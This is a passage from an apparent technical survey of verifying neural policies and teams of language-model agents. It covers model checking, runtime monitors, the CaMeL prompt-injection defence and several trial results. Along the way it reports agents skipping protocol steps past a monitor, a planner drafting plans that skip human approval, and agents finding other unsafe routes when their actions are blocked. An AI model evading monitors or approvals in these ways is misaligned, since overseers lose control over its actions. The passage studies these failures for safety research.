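The horizon *t* went up to 9. The formulas nest one time limit inside another, so they can refer to events up to 18 steps from the start. With four agents of 16 recurrent units each, 18 steps involve 4 × 16 × 18 = 1,152 units. Checking time grew almost exponentially with *t*, and bound propagation alone settled no case.

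According to the paper, the second formula is true for both team sizes and the first is false. This is impossible with the formulas as printed, because the second implies the first. If agent 1 reaches a landmark within *t* steps and stays for *t* steps, its stay overlaps with every period in which the first formula requires a visit. The two names are probably swapped, since the paper's text introduces the properties in the opposite order. If so, agent 1 always returned to a landmark within the time limit but did not always stay.

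Both formulas concern only agent 1, so the verdicts don't show whether the team covers all the landmarks or avoids collisions. The checker still has to include the other agents' policies, because agent 1 reacts to their positions.

### How large a single network can be

Verifiers can handle far larger networks when they only have to answer one question about a network's inputs and outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find an input that violates it.

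The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The tools had to determine whether small changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 of its pixel values, could change its classification. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, and the next three tools proved 16, 15 and 15. The lunar lander policy has about 3,400 parameters if its recurrent layers are standard, and the four policies in the landmark task have about 1,500 in total. VGGNet16 therefore has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the largest policy in the closed-loop tests.

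In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, and the judges counted one of its answers as wrong. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 answers, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Other tools were less reliable; NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. One set of 80 questions, about the stability of a neural controller for a simulated drone, used a network with only 275 parameters. The top two tools answered all 80, but the next two found 9 and 8 counterexamples respectively and proved nothing. The VGGNet16 questions are probably easier than the network's size suggests, because each concerns small changes to one known image. The ranges of values inside the network can then stay narrow, so many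 units are always on or always off.

### Why closed loops are harder

In a closed loop, each action affects the next observation, so the ranges widen over time. Suppose a robot is at most 1 metre from a line, on either side, and moves halfway back at each step. After ten steps, its true distance is at most 1 millimetre. But a method that stores the position and the move as separate ranges adds a position of up to 1 metre to a move of up to half a metre, and gets 1.5 metres after the first step. After ten steps, its bound is about 58 metres. Bounds that track how the move depends on the position avoid this error in a linear example, but ReLU units and curved dynamics reintroduce some of it at every step.

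The number of network copies also grows with the number of agents and steps. For comparison, one set of competition problems uses networks with 300 ReLU units that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN took around two seconds on many of them. With networks of similar size in a closed loop, VenMAS's single program timed out on half of the cases at four and five steps. VenMAS is several years older and ran on a desktop computer, so the closed loop does not explain the whole difference.

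Memory complicates verification further because the verifier must account for which hidden states can occur with which observations. If it allows every combination, it may report violations that no history can produce. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a mismatch between the standard methods, which analyse fixed inputs, and agents whose correctness depends on histories and interactions. It adds that the local observations and histories of several agents may jointly cause a violation. In the landmark task, the number of joint actions per step also grows from 25 with two agents to 625 with four.

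Replacing the recurrent policy with a finite automaton doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that extract such automata divide the hidden states into discrete groups, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. Dividing each of one landmark agent's 16 hidden values into ten intervals would give 10¹⁶ groups. The paper also notes that computing the sets of reachable states becomes intractable as runs get longer, even if the verifier only over-approximates them.

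Given a candidate invariant, a closed-loop property can sometimes be reduced to a single input-output question. The cersyve set of competition questions uses this approach for control tasks. A trained network marks certain states as safe, and the benchmark combines this network with the policy and the dynamics into one larger network. The verifier must then check, over the whole bounded state space, that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that no step from a marked state leads to an unmarked one. The verifier analyses only one step, but a proof covers any number of steps from a marked state.

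Three tools answered all 12 of these questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The tasks have two to six state variables. An invariant for the four-agent landmark task would have to cover 64 hidden values as well as the agents' positions.

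## Trials of verified protocols for teams of language-model agents

The largest policies in the closed-loop tests above have a few thousand parameters, while language models have billions. Researchers who want to verify teams of language-model agents therefore check only the software and rules around the model, such as which messages agents may exchange, who may lock a shared file and in what order a plan calls its tools. Wherever the language model would make a decision, the checker tries every option the protocol lists.

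This is the free-choice model again, and it over-approximates the agents' choices among the listed options. But it also assumes that the agents do nothing outside the list, so a proof about the protocol covers the real team only if the agents follow it.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs the protocol and a model checker finds its faults. The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of a job for several agents and writes a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which they can send each other messages. It then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation close to pseudocode. A translator turns the programs into the specification language TLA+, and the model checker TLC explores the reachable states.

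In PlusCal, the words "either … or" mark a free choice. Suppose language models steer the two corridor robots, and robot A may either lock the corridor or send B the message "you first". TLC tries both branches, in every order the two robots might act, even if A's language model would almost always pick the same branch.

TLC checks four main properties:

- **Mutual exclusion.** Two agents never hold the same lock.
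- **Deadlock freedom.** Until all agents have finished, at least one of them can take a step.
- **No orphan locks.** When all agents have finished, nobody still holds a lock.
- **Channel drainage.** When all agents have finished, no message is left unread.

All four properties have the form G φ, where φ describes a single state, so they are safety properties. If one fails, the designer receives the counterexample and revises the programs.

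In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into a run. The data analyst had finished after handling one request from each of the four researchers. The reviewer sent one section back for revision, and the researcher who wrote it asked the analyst for new data, which never came. This left the reviewer waiting for the researcher and the editor waiting for the reviewer. The designer changed the analyst's program to keep accepting requests until every researcher was done. After a second repair, which fixed a similar fault in the reviewer's program, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

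Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks, and all of them eventually produced a protocol that passed the checker. Thirty (62.5 per cent) passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 needed between one and four repairs. The first attempt succeeded on 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that used locks without messages passed at the first attempt, including one with seven agents, so the messages caused the difficulty. Of the 29 failed attempts, 20 were deadlocks, 5 exceeded the checker's time limit, 3 contained syntax errors and 1 left a message unread. No successful check took more than a minute.

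### Running the protocols

To test whether verified protocols help real agents, Xia and colleagues ran teams on two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, in simulated workplaces. They compared four designs:

- **Topology monitor.** Each agent's prompt contains its PlusCal program. A monitor rejects any operation that uses an undeclared channel, lock or message label.
- **Prompt only.** The agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but the monitor doesn't check operations against the topology.
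- **Mediator.** A separate program carries out all lock and channel operations on the agents' behalf and prevents violations.
- **Chat only.** The agents talk in a shared chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

The trial ran each design on 48 tasks with two models and three levels of injected faults, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table shows the 432 runs per design that used gpt-5-mini.

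| Design | Runs with deadlock or livelock | Tool calls blocked by a resource in use | Runs that met all objectives | Objectives met, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 4.5% | 1.9% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Topology monitor | 8.8% | 3.2% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Prompt only | 21.1% | 7.3% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 61.2% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two designs. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with halving the drop. However, the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same protocol, and their average still fell about twice as far, so enforcement is more likely to explain the smaller drop.

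Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of verification by running two protocols for each of 15 tasks, one that had failed the check and one that had passed, both under the topology monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1 per cent) with the failed protocols and in 19 of 135 (14.1 per cent) with those that passed. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent. The gap was smallest without injected faults, probably because faults cause retries, which lead to rare orders of events that the failed protocols cannot handle.

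This is the best evidence in the paper that model checking helps agents when they run, but the gain applies to protocols that were faulty at first. The check changed nothing for the 30 tasks whose first protocol passed. A deadlock in the model also does not always occur in trials. In one of the 15 tasks, the failed protocol let a developer and a build program each hold a lock that the other needed. None of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock, although it met fewer objectives than the repaired version when the researchers injected faults.

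### Why teams with a verified protocol still get stuck

Under the topology monitor, 8.8 per cent of all runs and 14.1 per cent of those in the paired test got stuck, although TLC had proved every protocol free of deadlock.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents taking steps out of order, which the monitor doesn't prevent. Suppose that robot A should ask "may I go?" and then wait for an answer, while robot B should wait for the question and then answer it. This protocol cannot deadlock if both robots follow it. But if A's language model skips ahead and waits for the answer first, both robots wait forever. The monitor doesn't block this, because A is allowed to receive messages on that channel. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track which step each agent has reached.

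A second reason is that TLC never checked for livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. If both robots keep answering "you first", each can always take another step, so there is no deadlock, but neither crosses. Ruling this out requires a liveness property. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because some legitimate protocols need not end, such as one in which a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times. They measured deadlock and livelock together, so we cannot tell how many of the stuck runs contradict the proof and how many fall outside it.

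TLC also normally limits each channel to three messages, although a channel in the running system can hold any number. The paper describes this limit as a condition that TLC checks, so a fourth message counts as a violation. A pass would then mean that no channel exceeds the limit while agents follow the protocol, but an agent that keeps resending a message could still exceed it.

Xia and colleagues repeated the check on five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four tasks passed at every limit, which was guaranteed if the limit works as described. The check on the fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out after five minutes at all three limits, yet the main results list the task as verified in under a minute. The version in the main results probably had a tighter limit or simpler retry rules.

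### Semantic drift

When TLC runs out of time, it returns no counterexample to guide the repair. The designer then has to make the protocol easier to check, usually by removing branches or retries. Xia and colleagues call the result semantic drift, because the protocol may no longer do what the task description specifies.

Suppose an editor may return a draft to its author as often as necessary. The checker has to follow every possible sequence of revisions, combined with everything the other agents might do. If the designer allows only one revision, there are fewer states to check and the check may succeed. The proof is valid for the new protocol, but when a draft needs a second revision, the agents either have no instructions or must accept a bad draft.

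In the paired test, verification clearly helped on tasks whose first protocol had deadlocked, but the results were mixed on tasks where the check had timed out. One timed-out task showed no difference between the failed and verified protocols, and another showed only a moderate difference.

The designer can also simplify retries in the model but keep them unchanged in the running system, which Xia and colleagues list as another remedy for timeouts. The agents then keep the behaviour that the task needs, but the proof no longer covers that behaviour. The model is then idealised, like the earlier rule that replaced robot B's network.

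### Stricter enforcement

The mediator prevents the deviations that the topology monitor lets through, and about half as many runs got stuck with it as with the monitor. But only 44.7 per cent of runs with the mediator met all objectives, compared with 81.5 per cent with the monitor. According to Xia and colleagues, the mediator could not adapt when an ordinary tool failed unexpectedly, so the last few objectives often remained unmet. Agents under the monitor could improvise as long as they used the declared channels and locks.

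Dantas and colleagues found a similar loss, which they call the verifier tax, in agents that handle transactions. When 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The cause was different in this study, where the agents found other unsafe routes to their goals.

How strictly a protocol should be enforced probably depends on the language model. With gpt-5-mini, prompt-only teams met more objectives than teams under the mediator, but with gpt-5-nano they met fewer. Stronger models may follow a written protocol more reliably, which would make strict enforcement less useful.

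For some jobs, a team may not be worth using. A single agent that did the tasks one after another cost about $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for a monitored team. It took about 304 seconds, compared with the team's 93, but it had no other agents to wait for. Xia and colleagues don't report how many objectives the single agent met.

### Checking workflows before they run

In many commercial systems, a program rather than a prompt determines which step comes next. Developers define a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls, routing decisions and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from software written in four popular frameworks. It keeps the steps and the connections between them, but omits all text that the model reads or writes.

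Agentproof then runs six checks on the graph, such as whether every step can lead to an exit. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so a test that uses an urgent email would miss the fault, but the graph check finds it at once.

Users can also write temporal policies, which the tool turns into automata and checks on every path through the graph. One such policy, "a draft leads to a human review", is written with the operator F, but the tool's definition only forbids a second draft before a review. A workflow that drafts one email and never has it reviewed would therefore comply.

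Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. It found structural faults in 5 workflows, including all the planted ones, and flagged 10 workflows for having no human approval step. Some of those 10 were low-risk jobs that arguably didn't need one. The results show that the tool can detect these faults, but not how common they are in practice. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, so speed is not an obstacle.

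A simple mistake in extracting the graph could make the result wrong. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, the tool identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a step called "manager sign-off" as a model call and raise a false alarm. It could also mistake a model call named "humanize text" for an approval and miss a real problem.

A correct graph doesn't guarantee that each step does its job, so *Lean4Agent* (2026) makes its assumption about the steps explicit. The user states what must be true before and after each step, and the tool verifies that earlier steps provide what later ones need. The proof assumes only that any model call that starts with the right inputs *can* produce a result that meets its stated conditions. It therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not that a given run will succeed.

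### Checking the plan that will run

Many agents write a new plan for each request instead of following a fixed workflow. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate such plans into transition systems and the expected behaviour into LTL, and then ran a model checker. A mistake in either translation can make the result wrong.

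*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids translating the plan with a language model. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and checks each tool call when it happens.

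CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the interpreter calls any tool. An ordinary program converts the Python code into a finite transition system and labels each state with the tool in use, the tools already used and whether any input comes from an untrusted source. The model checker nuXmv then tests CTL formulas. For an agent that responds to security alerts, one formula is

AG (*isolate_host* → *approval_requested*),

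which means that the agent never cuts a computer off from the network without first asking for approval. If a formula fails, the planning model receives the counterexample and can write a new plan.

Because the interpreter runs the same program that CaMeLoT checked, the agent cannot skip a step, whereas an agent in TraceFix can. The model leaves out the data, so every condition and loop becomes a free choice, and tools are black boxes. If a plan isolates a computer only when an alert is serious, the model includes a run in which the agent isolates it regardless of the alert's severity.

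Loops in the model, like the merged states described earlier, can make a true liveness property fail the check. If a plan handles ten alerts in a loop and then closes the ticket, the model includes a run that never leaves the loop. The checker could avoid this by assuming that every loop ends, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't mention such an assumption. The hand-written plans in their liveness tests have no loops, so the problem did not arise.

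The first experiment tested whether CaMeL's own policies could be reproduced. Of the 28 policies, 22 could be fully expressed, and most of the other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a file. Both systems then handled 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks. In 22 of these tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. They agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the remaining 75.

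None of these tasks involved an attack, yet CaMeLoT blocked 24 plans and CaMeL blocked 26. Repair was almost entirely switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the blocked tasks would have succeeded with a second plan.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a safe plan for handling a security alert and made seven unsafe versions, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules about order and eventual outcomes that CaMeL cannot express. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a language model wrote in response to careless instructions, such as a request to skip the approval because time was short.

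### Checking recorded runs

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also represents the language model by free choice, within a state machine of about 120 states that describes what the surrounding software is doing. It includes 23 LTL templates for memory, tool calls, external skills and contact with humans. One template forbids sending an email any time after deleting a file.

In the main experiment, Fang recorded what an agent did in 15 scenarios and tested the recordings against the formulas, rather than checking every run of this machine. This can find violations in the recorded runs, but it cannot rule them out in others.

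| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LTL check of the full recording | 86.67% |
| Separate conditions for each action, no temporal logic | 80.00% |
| Hand-coded rules during the run | 46.67% |
| Assume-guarantee version of the LTL check | 26.67% |
| Neural classifier | 13.33% |
| LTL monitor during the run | 6.67% |

The study gives little reason to prefer temporal logic to simpler checks. The LTL check beat simple conditions by one scenario out of 15, and Fang reports that the difference is not statistically significant. The LTL monitor missed nearly every violation, which Fang says happened because violations took longer to unfold than the monitor's time limits allowed. In every row, the accuracy and the share of missed violations add up to exactly 100 per cent, so "accuracy" seems to mean the share of violations caught, with no penalty for false alarms. Dantas and colleagues rate the study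 as having a high risk of bias.

### When agents act on outdated information

A team can follow its protocol exactly and still make mistakes because language models are slow. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June. While it spends several seconds writing a flight booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the wrong day, although no component has failed.

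Khan's model reduces each operation of an agent to three phases: it reads shared data, generates a response and writes the result. The content of the response is left open. Khan describes four anomalies in TLA+, and TLC found an example of each with two agents and at most four operations:

- **Stale generation.** The data changes while the agent is generating, as in the flight booking.
- **Phantom tool.** A tool that the agent has chosen is gone by the time it acts.
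- **Causal cascade.** An agent builds on another agent's result, which is later withdrawn.
- **Tool-effect reordering.** Actions such as payments or emails take effect in the wrong order.

Khan wrote programs that detect the anomalies and used the verification tool Verus to prove them sound (every alarm is real) and complete (no anomaly is missed). The proofs assume that the model's output is determined by what it has read. Language models sample their words at random, but the assumption holds for systems that record each output and replay it. For other systems, Khan claims only that the detectors are sound, so they may miss anomalies.

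In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three kinds of work. Khan designed the first and third kinds of work to be extreme cases, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems. Khan also reproduced a related fault in an existing agent application, ByteDance's deer-flow, where one update silently overwrote another.

Locks prevent stale generation only if an agent holds them while its model is generating, which keeps the other agents waiting. In Khan's tests, this multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The alternative is to let agents work without waiting and check, before each write, whether the data they read has changed. If it has, the agent must start again. This increased token use by about 8 per cent on one kind of work, with no clear increase on the others.

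Agents can also break a shared rule when each acts reasonably on what it sees. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

In Sterling's design, agents can only propose actions. A conventional program with access to the whole state accepts a proposal only if every stated rule remains true afterwards. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the language models propose, even if an attacker controls the models. Unlike TraceFix's proof, this one doesn't assume that the agents follow instructions, but it too covers only safety properties.

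## Trials of learned models and runtime monitors

Sterling's program needs no model of the agents because it inspects each proposed action before it is carried out. Runtime monitors work on the same principle. Another way to avoid writing a model by hand is to estimate one from recordings of the agent. Both methods work with the real agent, including its neural network. But a monitor can use only the current run, and a learned model reflects only the recorded runs.

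### What a monitor can decide from a finite run

At any moment, a monitor has received only the finite beginning of a run. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors with three verdicts: "false" if no continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a verdict of "true" or "false" never changes, because it already covers every continuation.

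| Formula | Can the verdict become "true"? | Can it become "false"? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*crash* | No, the robots might crash later | Yes, when they crash |
| F (*a* ∧ *b*) | Yes, when both are across | No, they might still cross |
| ¬*b* U *a* | Yes, when A gets across | Yes, when B gets across first |
| "A is across within five steps" | Yes, when A gets across | Yes, after the fifth step |
| G (*request* → F *grant*) | No, a later request might get no answer | No, the grant might still come |

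No finite run can refute an "eventually" requirement, because the required event could still happen later. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation once the deadline passes.

The formula in the last row can never get a definite verdict. In the standard terminology, recounted in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), a finite run is "ugly" for a formula if no finite continuation leads to "true" or "false", and a formula with ugly runs is non-monitorable. A run in which both robots have waited so far is inconclusive for ¬*b* U *a*, but it isn't ugly, since the next step may produce a verdict.

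A monitor can rewrite the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. While both robots wait, ¬*b* U *a* stays as it is. It becomes *true* once A is across, and *false* if B is across and A isn't. After an unanswered request, G (*request* → F *grant*) becomes F *grant* ∧ G (*request* → F *grant*), and no later step can turn this into *false*. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that this technique is sound and complete for finite runs.

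A monitor can decide more if it has a model of the system. With the corridor table, it could report that F (*a* ∧ *b*) is false as soon as the robots crash, because a crash is permanent in the table. It could also report that G ¬*crash* is true once both robots are across. Both verdicts depend on the table being accurate.

Some events are invisible to the monitor. In one of Bollig's examples, every hidden error eventually produces a visible signal, so the monitor detects them all, but the delay has no upper limit. The monitor would never detect an error that had no visible effect.

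### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

Even an immediate "false" may come too late to prevent harm. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their monitor estimates the risk of a violation in advance:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on". The answers at a given moment form a symbolic state.
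2. A program counts how often each symbolic state follows each other one in recorded runs, and turns the counts into a Markov chain.
3. The model checker PRISM computes, for each state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe one.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current state and intervenes if this probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that the robot's chain has three states. In Present, the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In Away, the stove is on and the robot has been out for less than ten minutes. In Unsafe, it has been out for longer. The recordings contain these transitions:

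| From | To Present | To Away | To Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 116 | 12 | Impossible |
| Away | 11 | 5 | 1 |

ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. From Present, the robot therefore stays with probability 117/130 = 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1. From Away, it returns with probability 12/20 = 0.6, stays away with probability 0.3 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.1. The risk over n steps can be calculated from the risk over n − 1 steps.

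| Steps ahead | Risk from Present | Risk from Away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5% |

For example, the last figure is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 0.01. If the monitor calculates risk over three steps and its limit is 10 per cent, it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. Without the added 1s, the three-step risk from Away would be 8.5 per cent, and the monitor would not intervene.

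ProbGuard normally sets no limit on the number of steps. In this small chain, the risk would then be 100 per cent from both states, because the robot would keep cooking and leaving until it broke the rule. An unlimited forecast is useful only if the chain also has a safe ending, such as a finished meal with the stove off.

### Household and driving trials

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini and 30 recorded runs per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

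| Intervention | Risk tolerated | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent whenever it set off the monitor prevented 94 per cent of unsafe runs, but also 82 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have been completed. Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than stopping the agent at a tolerated risk of 50 per cent.

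The driving trials used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor checked whether Apollo avoided collisions and obeyed traffic rules with deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. The researchers measured how long before each violation the monitor first warned of it, in seven scenarios, and how often it raised an alarm in safe runs.

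| Risk tolerated | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe case, so a warning at that setting does not distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. The shortest gave 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

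### How accurate the chain is

Wang and colleagues prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, they calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being monitored. Both trials used 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for these guarantees, and the researchers say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful with little data.

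Driving is a difficult case because the car's symbolic state stays the same in more than 99.9 per cent of steps, and some transitions have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Suppose a car can leave a state in two ways, to a safe ending or to a crash, each with probability 0.000005 per step. The true risk of a crash is then 50 per cent. If we estimate the crash probability per step as 0.00001, an error of 0.000005, the computed risk rises to 67 per cent.

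The guarantee also assumes that the next symbolic state depends only on the current one. Suppose our robot leaves the kitchen either to answer the phone, with a 2 per cent risk of staying out too long, or to collect a parcel, with an 18 per cent risk. If both errands are equally common and the symbolic state doesn't record which one the robot is on, the chain gives a 10 per cent risk for both, however many recordings are used.

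Rare events may be missing from the recordings. If an accident happens in 1 per cent of runs, a set of 30 recordings has a 74 per cent chance of not including it. Adding 1 to each count helps only if the expert has listed the transition as possible, and ProbGuard skips this step for driving because it would require far too many runs.

The chain also treats the agent and its surroundings as fixed. ProbGuard builds the chain from recordings made before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards, so a new language model or a partner with different habits can make it wrong. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and the recordings don't show how it acts after one. Because the chain replaces everyone's choices with frequencies, we cannot use it to evaluate a coalition formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a*. It shows how often A got across with the partners it had, but not whether A could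 get across against others.

### Checking messages in a negotiation

A simpler monitor checks only the form and order of messages, much as TraceFix's monitor rejects undeclared channels and labels. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) placed such a monitor between two negotiating language-model agents. The monitor returns a message to the sender if, for example, the turn number is wrong or the deadline has changed. Albayaydh and Zhao don't prove anything about the negotiation as a whole.

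In the main task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they score 400 points together, the best possible total. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75 per cent of the best total. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with two Llama models. The table shows the scores in trials that ended in agreement, as a share of the best total.

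| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message rules, unchecked | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message rules, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message rules, unchecked | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
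| Llama 4 Scout | Message rules, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The first row understates success, because two of the three apparent failures were agreements that the scoring program missed. Checking the messages hardly changed the average scores. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made the results less variable for both models, but the small difference for Llama 4 Scout in 30 trials could easily be due to chance.

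One of the printed rules would also prevent ordinary bargaining, because it requires that the two agents' latest claims on each good add up to no more than the whole. If one agent claims 70 per cent of A, the other may then claim at most the 30 per cent it has just been offered. The paper doesn't report how often the monitor intervened, so we cannot tell whether it enforced this rule.

In a second task, three agents bid for one item in a sealed auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time with both language models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. A formal model that assumes rational bidders would therefore idealise Llama 3.1 8B, and neither the message checks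 nor the outcomes would reveal this.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the message rules on this task.

### A systematic review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. After removing duplicates, they had 71 records. One reviewer screened these and included 38 studies.

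They later repeated the search to test the screening. Three of them judged 37 records and agreed well, but the new search returned only 13 of the 38 studies. It also found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed, though they already existed in May.

The review rates the evidence for nine claims with an adapted version of GRADE, a scale from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four kinds of weakness it has, such as a narrow test domain or a single supporting study. Two claims ended at Moderate and seven at Very Low, including the claim about ProbGuard's driving warnings. A Very Low rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

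GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer this starting point to lower every rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so the ratings would have to drop by two levels, which would make all nine claims Very Low.

The review also misstates one of ProbGuard's results. It gives the household agent's completion rate with the monitor as 80.4 per cent, but the rate was 47.74 per cent. The 80.4 per cent figure is the share of the unmonitored agent's completions that remained with the monitor.

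### The study behind the verifier tax

The verifier tax is another claim rated Very Low, and it comes from a single study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). In that study, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and complete in most settings.

The study tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In the basic design, the agent's tool calls took effect at once. In the strictest design, a verifier first compared each proposed action with the company's rules and could send it back. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so this was not a test of a monitor built from temporal formulas. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs.

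| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

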